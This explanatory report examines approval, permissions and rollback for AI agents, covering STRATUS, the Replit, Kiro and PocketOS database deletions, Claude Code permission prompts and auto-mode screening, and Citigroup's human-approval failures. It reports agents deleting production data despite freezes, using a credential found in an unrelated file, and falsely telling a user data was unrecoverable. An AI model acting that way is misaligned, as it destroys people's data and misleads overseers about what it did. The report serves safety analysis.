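If approval takes too long, a company can instead reduce *L* by making mistakes easier to reverse. STRATUS, which Yinfang Chen and others presented in December 2025, takes this approach. It uses separate agents to detect, diagnose and repair a fault. After the repair agent makes a change, the system checks whether the service is healthier. If it isn't, the system returns to a safe earlier state and tries something else. Chen and others call the goal "transactional no-regression", meaning that a failed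 repair should not leave the service worse off than before.

For the web shop, such an agent might raise the database's connection limit from 100 to 300. If errors fall, the agent keeps the new limit. If the database runs out of memory and errors rise, it sets the limit back to 100 and tries another repair.

Letting the agent make a change and undo it if it's bad can cost much less than asking for approval first. Suppose a bad change adds three minutes of outage before the agent undoes it, at a cost of $15,000. If 10% of changes are bad, the average cost is $1,500 per change. Waiting six minutes for an engineer costs $30,000 every time, whether the change is good or bad.

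According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents on AIOpsLab and ITBench. That is little evidence of how dependable STRATUS is, because some earlier agents did very badly. ITBench also had a flaw that favoured quick fixes. Clark and colleagues report that repeatedly restarting programs would "solve" 8 of its 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the fault.

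Clark and colleagues credit the ability to undo and retry for STRATUS's overall repair rate of 78.5%, the highest in their test. But Claude Code, using the same model without that ability, reached 75.6%, and with 270 runs each, the three-point gap could easily be chance. When the researchers added brief, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system, STRATUS fell to 61.1% while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. Several of STRATUS's creators also worked on the test, so they had no obvious reason to make STRATUS look bad. The results don't isolate the effect of undoing a change, but they give little support for relying on it in a busy production system.

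The method also depends on the health check. A repair can pass a check made too soon and then fail at the next restart, as often happened in *Incident-Arena*. The check also won't detect harm outside what it measures, such as the deletion of old tables that the web shop doesn't need to stay online.

Some actions can't be undone, even when the check finds a problem. Restoring the connection limit doesn't bring back orders that customers abandoned in the meantime. The agent also can't take back a restart, an email to customers or the deletion of a table's only copy. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a single task may change files, a database, configuration settings and a web service, each of which keeps earlier versions in its own way or not at all. It proposes giving every task an identifier that follows it into each system, so that software can find all the task's changes,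 restore earlier versions where they exist and compensate for the rest.

During an outage, other engineers and agents may be changing the same system. Restoring the whole configuration could erase a colleague's repair, as with the file snapshots in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, so the agent should reverse only its own change.

A company could let its agent adjust the connection limit without asking, if the change can be undone, but require approval before the agent deletes anything. Azure's run modes alone aren't enough to set this up, because each one applies to a whole response plan or scheduled task. The company could put the plan in Autonomous mode but withhold the agent's permission to delete databases. The agent would then make routine repairs without asking, but would have to request temporary access before deleting a database.

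## Replit, Kiro and PocketOS: production systems deleted by coding agents

Denying an agent permission to delete is a stronger safeguard than telling it to ask first. Coding agents, which write and run software, deleted a production database in July 2025 and another in April 2026. Production systems serve real customers and are separate from the development and staging systems where programmers build and test. According to press reports, an agent also deleted part of an Amazon service in December 2025. In all three cases, an instruction, a default setting or a company's normal procedure called for approval.

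### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the chat

Replit's agent builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app this way. He declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing. SFist (2025) reported that he also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database. It held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

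Replit used a single database for both development and production, so the agent's development credentials also allowed it to delete live data. SaaStr says it hadn't realised this. It also says that Replit gave customers no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin could only repeat his instructions in the chat.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries returned nothing. A language model generates such an explanation the same way as any other reply, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, but The Stack pointed out that the public quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin eventually recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), and said that next time he would challenge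 what the agent told him.

The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for a quickly built test project, and notes that Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of prompts. Without that sequence, it is hard to say why the agent acted as it did. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

### Kiro: two explanations for one interruption

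Kiro is Amazon's coding agent. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, reportedly stopped working in one region of mainland China for about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The outage became widely known in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", as Reuters quoted the report. It is unclear what the engineers had asked Kiro to fix; a senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder said only that they had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

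In the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. A change would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers in this case didn't need it. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

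Amazon then published a rebuttal, in which it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the fault lay in a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use) and that any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. It adds that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it.

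The accounts also differ on a second incident. Several employees told the Financial Times that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had caused it. Amazon first said the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later, in its rebuttal, called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

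Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree less about the December interruption than the headlines suggest. Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, while the sources describe which tool initiated it. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. An engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand, but wouldn't necessarily have done so. Amazon is right about the remedy, since a correctly configured role would have prevented either Kiro or an engineer from deleting the environment.

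### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

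1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging system when it found that two credentials didn't match.
2. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
3. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

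The only approval rules Crane describes were written instructions. The agent later quoted one that prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover database volumes. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation deserves the same caution as the Replit agent's, although it fits the events better.

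The volume's ordinary backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database even though the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

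Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than thirty hours later he still did not know whether it could recover the data. Railway could, because it also kept disaster backups at another site. Its chief executive said his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). By then about two days had passed since the deletion.

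Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane says Railway's tokens all had full access and that customers had spent years asking for narrower ones. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that the process didn't make this choice obvious. As he describes them, these limits control where a token works, not which operations it can perform. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted the production database, but one created to change production domains apparently still could have.

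Another Railway customer had reported on 13 April that they deleted the wrong production volume with the same command while trying to fix a fault (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Railway staff therefore knew about this difference, which had come to light without an AI agent, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database.

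### An instruction to ask and a permission to act

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, which is text that a language model takes into account when it chooses its next step. A permission is a rule that another system applies to every request, whatever the model has chosen. For a PostgreSQL database, the difference might look like this:

```sql
-- Instruction, in the agent's prompt:
--   "Do not change the database without my approval."

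-- Permission, in the database:
CREATE ROLE coding_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO coding_agent;
```

Suppose the model writes the command `DELETE FROM executives`. If the agent logs in as the database's owner, PostgreSQL deletes the records, even if the agent was instructed not to delete anything. If it logs in as `coding_agent`, which can only read, PostgreSQL returns an error. Repeating the instruction eleven times may make a deletion less likely, but the read-only role makes it impossible through that login.

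An agent with read-only access can't make a change even after a person approves it. A separate program with write access could run the command once a person has approved its exact text. AWS's incident-response agent does something similar by issuing temporary credentials for one approved operation.

A login's restrictions apply only when the agent uses that login, and an agent can use any credential it can find. If it has a read-only login but can also read a file containing the owner's password, it effectively has the owner's permissions. The PocketOS agent got from staging to production by using a credential it found. Kiro, if the newspaper's sources are right, already had the engineer's permissions and didn't need to find another credential. A company that wants to know what its agent can delete therefore has to check every credential on the machine, as well as those it deliberately gave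 the agent.

### Three controls applied to the three incidents

The table considers whether each control, working properly, would have helped.

| | Approval point in the agent's software | Approval enforced by the receiving system | Backup beyond the agent's credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, if it paused every command that changed the database and Lemkin refused | Yes. The database could have rejected changes from the agent | Yes, for recovering the data |
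| Kiro | Only if it was switched on and the engineer recognised the danger | Yes. AWS could have required a second person before any deletion | Perhaps for a faster rebuild, but not for preventing the interruption |
| PocketOS | Uncertain, because the request did not name the database | Yes. Railway could have held the deletion until a person confirmed it | Yes, for the data, but not for the disruption before recovery |

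The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with `curl`, an ordinary program for sending web requests, so an approval point that looked only for dangerous database commands could have missed it. Pausing every command would have held the request for review, but the request identified the volume only by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`. An engineer who shared the agent's assumption that this was a staging volume might well have approved it.

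Software that enforces a pause can also fail. Crane cites a bug in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop an agent from changing anything until the user approves. By his account, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. He says a Cursor employee called the bug critical in December 2025.

Enforcement by the receiving system is the best of the three for preventing a deletion, because it works whichever agent sends the command and whatever its instructions were. Crane suggests that Railway ask the customer to type the volume's name or to confirm by text message or email. But an agent can type a name and may be able to read email, so approval is real only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use.

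Railway's own agent provides a small example of this control working. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) reported in May 2026 that the agent claimed to have erased a volume and created a new one. Railway's support bot pointed out that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so Railway had never applied them. The agent had only proposed the deletion it claimed to have made. This illustrates why the receiving system should control whether a change is applied, though the evidence is modest because it comes from a bot reading screenshots.

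### What a checkpoint can't bring back

A checkpoint of an agent's state might include the few database records the agent had looked up, but not the thousands of others. If PocketOS had returned its agent to a checkpoint from before the deletion, the production volume would still have been missing, and the agent would have had no record of the deletion. It would have faced the same mismatched credentials, with the same token on the disk, and could have tried the same repair again.

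Replit's checkpoints seem to be an exception, since they could also restore a database. They relied on Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, which separately recorded changes to the data and typically kept that history for up to seven days. Replit could use a checkpoint's time to find the matching point in Neon's history, but could not have restored the database from the saved conversation alone.

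Replit now separates the recovery of production data from code rollbacks. Its checkpoints can return the code, the agent's memory and the development database to an earlier point, but a rollback "never touches your production database", according to Replit. To recover production data, a person has to start a separate restore and choose a time, which by default can be any second in the past seven days. This separation also prevents someone from erasing a week of real orders when they roll back a bad code change.

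A backup has to meet several conditions to be useful after an agent's mistake:

- **The agent can't delete it.** This has to be true of every credential the agent can find. A credential that can switch off backups or shorten how long the company keeps them is almost as dangerous.
- **It survives the deletion of the original.** Railway offered daily, weekly and monthly backups, but choosing all three would not have helped PocketOS if deleting the volume made them all unavailable.
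- **It is recent.** Everything since the last backup is lost. With a usable daily backup, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings, while the copy it first restored was missing three months.
- **The company keeps it long enough to notice the loss.** A 48-hour limit is enough if somebody notices immediately. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, the limit expires at six on Sunday, before most offices reopen.
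- **Somebody can restore it quickly.** The company should practise this before it needs to.

The last condition is easy to neglect when a provider holds the backup. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a solo developer describes how an agent deleted a production database on AWS. AWS still had a copy, but the developer had to buy a more expensive support plan before reporting the problem. AWS replied within 40 minutes, then took 24 hours to make the copy available. PocketOS also depended on a backup that it could not see or restore itself.

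### What the companies changed

Replit began separating development and production databases within days. The feature was in beta by 24 July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Masad also promised better rollback and a planning mode that would let customers talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit also gave the agent access to its recovery documentation, which should make another false claim about backups less likely.

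The agent can now read production data through a copy but can't change it, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*. This restriction would have prevented the deletion in Lemkin's case, whatever he had typed in the chat. The agent can still affect production when a customer publishes an app, because Replit then applies the agent's changes to the structure of the database, such as removing a column. Replit first warns about possible data loss and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a table, the customer must confirm that it is a rename, or Replit drops the data. A customer who clicks through the warnings can still lose live records. Some older apps may still share one database between development and production, and Replit explains how to check for this.

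Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards" after the Kiro interruption, but the only one it names is mandatory peer review for access to production. This resembles the maker-checker rule in banks. The review could stop a deletion if a colleague approves each change, but if the colleague approves only the engineer's access, an agent using that access could still delete something that neither of them expected.

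Railway now delays deletions made through the API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made in the dashboard, and also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab says the company will reconsider how customers choose a token's access. He also promotes Guardrails, a feature that lets administrators disable certain actions for other team members. When he wrote, Guardrails had only two policies, both about public network access, so neither would have prevented the deletion.

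Railway also recommends connecting agents through a newer service that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but the service can only limit agents that use it. The PocketOS agent found a long-lived token in a file and called the API directly. Another agent could do the same with an old token on a customer's laptop, although the customer would now have 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

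## Claude Code: how people answer repeated permission requests

An approval point would have helped PocketOS only if somebody had read the request before approving it. Reading each request carefully is hard when a coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day. In 2026 Anthropic published data on how people answer these requests in Claude Code, and then changed the default so that Claude Code no longer makes most of them.

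### The prompt and the settings that reduce it

A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains the command (`npm test`), a short description ("Run the test suite") and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin this way; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The user can add a comment to a plain yes or no, for example to explain a refusal.

Two of these answers also reduce later prompts. Choosing "don't ask again" for a command saves a rule that normally covers every future session in the same code repository. Users and administrators can also write their own rules to allow an action, deny it or require approval for it. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule.

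A permission mode sets what happens when no rule applies. Anthropic describes six:

| Mode | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most file edits, commands and network use |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the working folder without asking |
| Plan | Researches and proposes a plan, normally without editing until the user approves it |
| Auto | Has a second model check risky actions in place of the user |
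| Don't ask | Refuses anything that would need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Runs almost everything without a check |

Auto mode became the default on several paid plans in August 2026. Newer versions use it by default for interactive sessions on every plan.

### A 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Neither post states the number of people or prompts covered, or the period, so the difference may not reflect a change in behaviour.

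Both figures exclude requests that never reached a person. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, for instance by permitting anything run through Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Someone tired of reading prompts could therefore have stopped contributing to the approval rate.

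Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users more often let Claude work without any manual approval. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of interactive sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

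Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. The interruptions also don't show how often people caught something harmful. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by cause, users supplied missing context or a correction in 32% and found Claude slow, stuck or excessive in 17%.

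### Unread requests or sound ones?

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. It calls this "approval fatigue", which sets in when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. But careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were sound, and most requests probably concern routine commands.

It helps to split *d*, the reviewer's chance of stopping a wrong action in the earlier formula for when to ask, into two parts:

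*d* = (1 − *u*) × *s*

Here *u* is the share of requests that the reviewer approves without reading, and *s* is the chance that the reviewer detects a wrong request after reading it. Approval fatigue raises *u*. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for independent evidence, lowers *s*.

As an illustration, suppose an agent makes 200 requests, of which two are wrong. If *u* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.8, then *d* is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the reviewer catches 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 wrong requests on average. There is about a 90% chance that at least one gets through. Assuming nobody rejects a sound request, the approval rate barely registers the problem:

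| Reviewer | Wrong requests caught, on average | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and detects every error | 2 | 99.0% |
| *u* = 0.6, *s* = 0.8 | 0.64 | 99.7% |
| Reads nothing | 0 | 100% |

The calculation assumes that people are as likely to skip a wrong request as a sound one. An alarming command might attract more attention than average, while a wrong account number in an ordinary payment request probably wouldn't.

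Better data could separate the two explanations. A company can measure *d* directly by planting wrong requests and counting how many the reviewer stops. Reading time helps estimate *u*, since nobody can check a long command in half a second. Edits are useful too, because a reviewer who corrects an amount has presumably looked at it.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests. This gap is weak evidence that people neglect individual requests, because a plan contains many decisions to disagree with, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a small change.

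### Tests with planted errors

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the test was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so might a difference between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

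If a tester who read the command had an 80% chance of recognising the danger, a *d* of 0.136 would mean that 83% of the commands went unread. Anthropic published no reading times, so this can't be confirmed. The testers' own code was also not at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. An engineer protecting a real production database would probably do better. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people approve 97% of prompts because they have checked them.

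Reading the agent's work isn't always enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Lack of effort doesn't explain most of the misses, because participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 tasks. If the other six count as unread, *u* was 8% and *s* was 28/65, or 43%. Participants often reran a supplied example that could not have exposed the defect. In five tasks, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

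Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the difference may be time spent on the repair. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't resolve the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds, which makes the results more relevant to office work. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, including spending money and sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and people who approved each action individually stopped about 60% of these.

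The three detection rates, 14%, 39% and 60%, come from very different tasks and people, but they rise with the share of work that was wrong, from one prompt in a session to seven actions in 18. People may look harder when mistakes are common. If so, a queue in which one payment in fifty is wrong would be hard to review well.

### Fewer prompts

The benefit of using rules to reduce permission requests depends on which requests they remove. Suppose rules remove 160 harmless requests from the 200 in the example, and the reviewer, with only 40 left, now approves just 20% unread. The average number of wrong requests caught doubles from 0.64 to 1.28. But if the rules also let one of the two wrong requests through, the average falls back to 0.64.

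Yan tested a version of this by having some participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but fewer prompts did not make these participants more careful. They stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

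Rules based on past approvals can also make a bad habit permanent. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may come from fatigue.

### Approving a plan

Plan mode replaces many small decisions with one larger decision. Claude reads the code and writes a plan, which the user can edit before approving. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with plans.

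But a plan can't contain every detail. The first option on the approval screen normally starts the work in auto mode, so the user may never see the individual commands. A finance manager who approves a plan to "pay this week's matched invoices" has not checked the account number on each payment. The manager needs either a list of the exact payments or a separate request for each one.

### Automatic screening

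Auto mode allows reading and most edits in the project folder, and sends riskier actions to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. In the version Anthropic first described, a quick check flagged suspicious actions and a slower check examined only those. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which might have led it to allow a bad action.

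Anthropic published these error rates for that version:

| Test set | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions | Blocks a harmless action | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Allows a harmful action | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Allows a harmful action | 5.7% |

At the first two rates, screening would stop an average of 1.66 of the two wrong requests in the example, compared with 0.64 for the tired reviewer, and would block about 0.8 of the 198 harmless ones. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, permission to "clean up" some code doesn't cover overwriting its history.

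When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An "ask" rule can also require a person's approval for a chosen action, even in auto mode.

In the test with 1,053 testers, adding human approval to auto mode would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because people stopped just six that auto mode allowed. Reviewers might contribute more if they saw only a few difficult requests, but the test didn't examine that.

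Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A language model graded the harm, and the two modes may have attracted different users and tasks, so auto mode's screening may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

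### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. Monitoring can replace approval only where a late interruption still helps, as when an agent spends half an hour editing code and the user can stop it and reverse the edits. Anthropic's argument is weaker for a single irreversible step. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it.

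### Payment approvers and on-call engineers

Unlike payment approvers, programmers can run the code to see whether it works, and they can usually reverse a bad edit. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in finance may take much more effort. A payment to a fraudster can look correct until the real supplier complains. But a finance manager may see ten requests a day instead of hundreds, has an invoice to compare with each one, and is accountable for the result. The 13.6% detection rate therefore shouldn't be used as an estimate for payments.

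An on-call engineer's work is closer to the programmers' tasks, but the conditions are worse. Salerno and colleagues found that scrutiny depends on time pressure, trust and the consequences of an action. An engineer woken at two in the morning has a strong reason to approve a plausible restart quickly.

Knowing the work seems to matter more than being familiar with agents. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python resolved 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the result suggests choosing a payment approver who knows the suppliers over one who knows the software.

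Even a poor reviewer can be worth having for large payments. With *d* at 13.6%, reviewing the $48,000 payment in the earlier example would cost $24 and prevent an average loss of about $131.

A company can measure its own *d* by adding fake invoices with errors to the approval queue and blocking them from ever reaching the bank. It needs a fair number of these invoices, because if a manager stops 12 out of 20, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

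## Citigroup: a payment and a trade that passed human checks

The banks' maker-checker rule is a form of separation of duties, the principle that no single person should control a transaction from start to finish. The rule is meant to reduce the risk of theft, because a dishonest employee would need an accomplice, and of error, because a colleague may notice a wrong amount.

Two errors at Citigroup, in 2020 and 2022, are among the best documented failures of human approval in finance. Neither involved an AI agent. Courts and regulators obtained the records and published what people entered, saw on their screens and clicked. But nobody publishes notices about the wrong payments that checkers catch, so these cases can show how approval fails but not how often.

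### Revlon: three approvals of one mistake

In August 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for part of a newer one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest that had built up so far. Citibank was supposed to send out only this interest. The remaining principal, about $894 million, wasn't due for another three years.

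The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. It may have been the only way, according to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in the resulting lawsuit. Flexcube would then pay interest to all the lenders, while the employee directed the principal to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank. Most Flexcube payments went to outsiders, so the software sent money out of the bank unless somebody overrode the default.

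The override used three fields, named "front", "fund" and "principal". Under Citibank's manual, employees had to enter the wash account in all three. The employee entered it only in "principal", whose name suggests that it controls where the principal goes. Jesse Furman, the trial judge, found that all three people who handled the payment believed this was enough.

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval, because three people had to review each payment:

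| Role | What the person worked from | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, at a contractor based in India | The instruction to keep the principal in the wash account, and the Flexcube fields | Filling in one field would do it |
| Checker, a team manager at the same contractor | The fields as the maker had filled them in | The entries carried out the instruction |
| Approver, a Citibank senior manager in Delaware | A request noting that the principal was set to go to the wash account | The principal would stay in the bank |

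After the approver agreed, Flexcube displayed one more warning, that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the same warning would have appeared for a correct payment, and the checker continued. Citibank sent the lenders the full principal out of its own money and discovered the error the next day.

Citibank would probably have caught the mistake by comparing the outgoing payment with the money it had received from Revlon. Revlon had sent only enough to cover the interest, so the two amounts differed by hundreds of millions of dollars. A reviewer could have seen that gap without knowing about the three fields.

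### Getting the money back

Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The managers acting for the others kept more than $500 million. In February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep the money under a New York rule that sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt.

On 8 September 2022 the Second Circuit vacated that judgment and sent the case back to him. It held that the rule did not protect the managers, because they had notice of the mistake and because the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. The managers had reason to doubt that Revlon would repay the loan in full, three years early and unannounced. Parts of the loan were trading at 20% to 30% of face value because investors thought Revlon was deeply insolvent. All but one of the managers in the case had just authorised a lawsuit alleging that Revlon's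 debts exceeded its assets by as much as $1.71 billion.

Citibank therefore spent two years in court to establish that known, solvent financial firms had no right to keep its money.

### A $58 million trade entered as $444 billion

The second error involved one trader in London and a series of automatic warnings. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index. The trader wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The tool that could have prepared the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the sale directly into the order system.

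That system accepted either a dollar value or a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. One unit cost $7,684.40, so the entry created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator.

The trader checked the size, but in a field that depended on a price feed. The feed was down, and the software used a price of −1 instead of reporting an error, so the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected 58,000,000, and the minus sign may not have seemed odd on a sale. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

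At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could have cancelled everything but instead overrode the warnings that could be overridden. A last pop-up then showed 291 remaining orders with a total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

It is hard to blame the broken price field alone, because the trader then accepted a short message showing the correct total, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The FCA doesn't explain why. The trader had already seen the expected number once and may have treated the confirmation as a formality.

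| What happened to the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading system divided the orders into small pieces to sell over the day, which left some time to react. Even so, it sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, including some from orders it later suspended. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

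Two teams were supposed to catch such an error during trading. The team that normally watched Citigroup's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had dropped. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the trade, and followed up four hours later.

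The trader found the mistake at 09:07 after opening a separate risk system for another purpose. It showed Citigroup holding an $800 million position that would gain if shares fell, and the position was growing quickly. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. The trader went back to the order system and cancelled the trade at 09:10, after several attempts.

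### Hard limits and dismissible warnings

Traders could override a soft limit but not a hard one. Of the 711 messages, 65 were for hard limits, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The other 646 were warnings that traders could dismiss with one click. The hard limits blocked more than half of the basket by value, although one of them allowed up to $2 billion for a single share.

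The basket exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value, but the software could not calculate that total without market data. The warning that could have been most useful therefore showed only that the figure could not be found, and it was at the bottom of the list. The missing data weakened both the field the trader looked at and the warning that should have contradicted it.

Traders were also used to dismissing the pop-up. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that it appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before that, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides in this system were appropriate. People learn to click through warnings that usually mean nothing, as they do with the permission prompts of coding agents.

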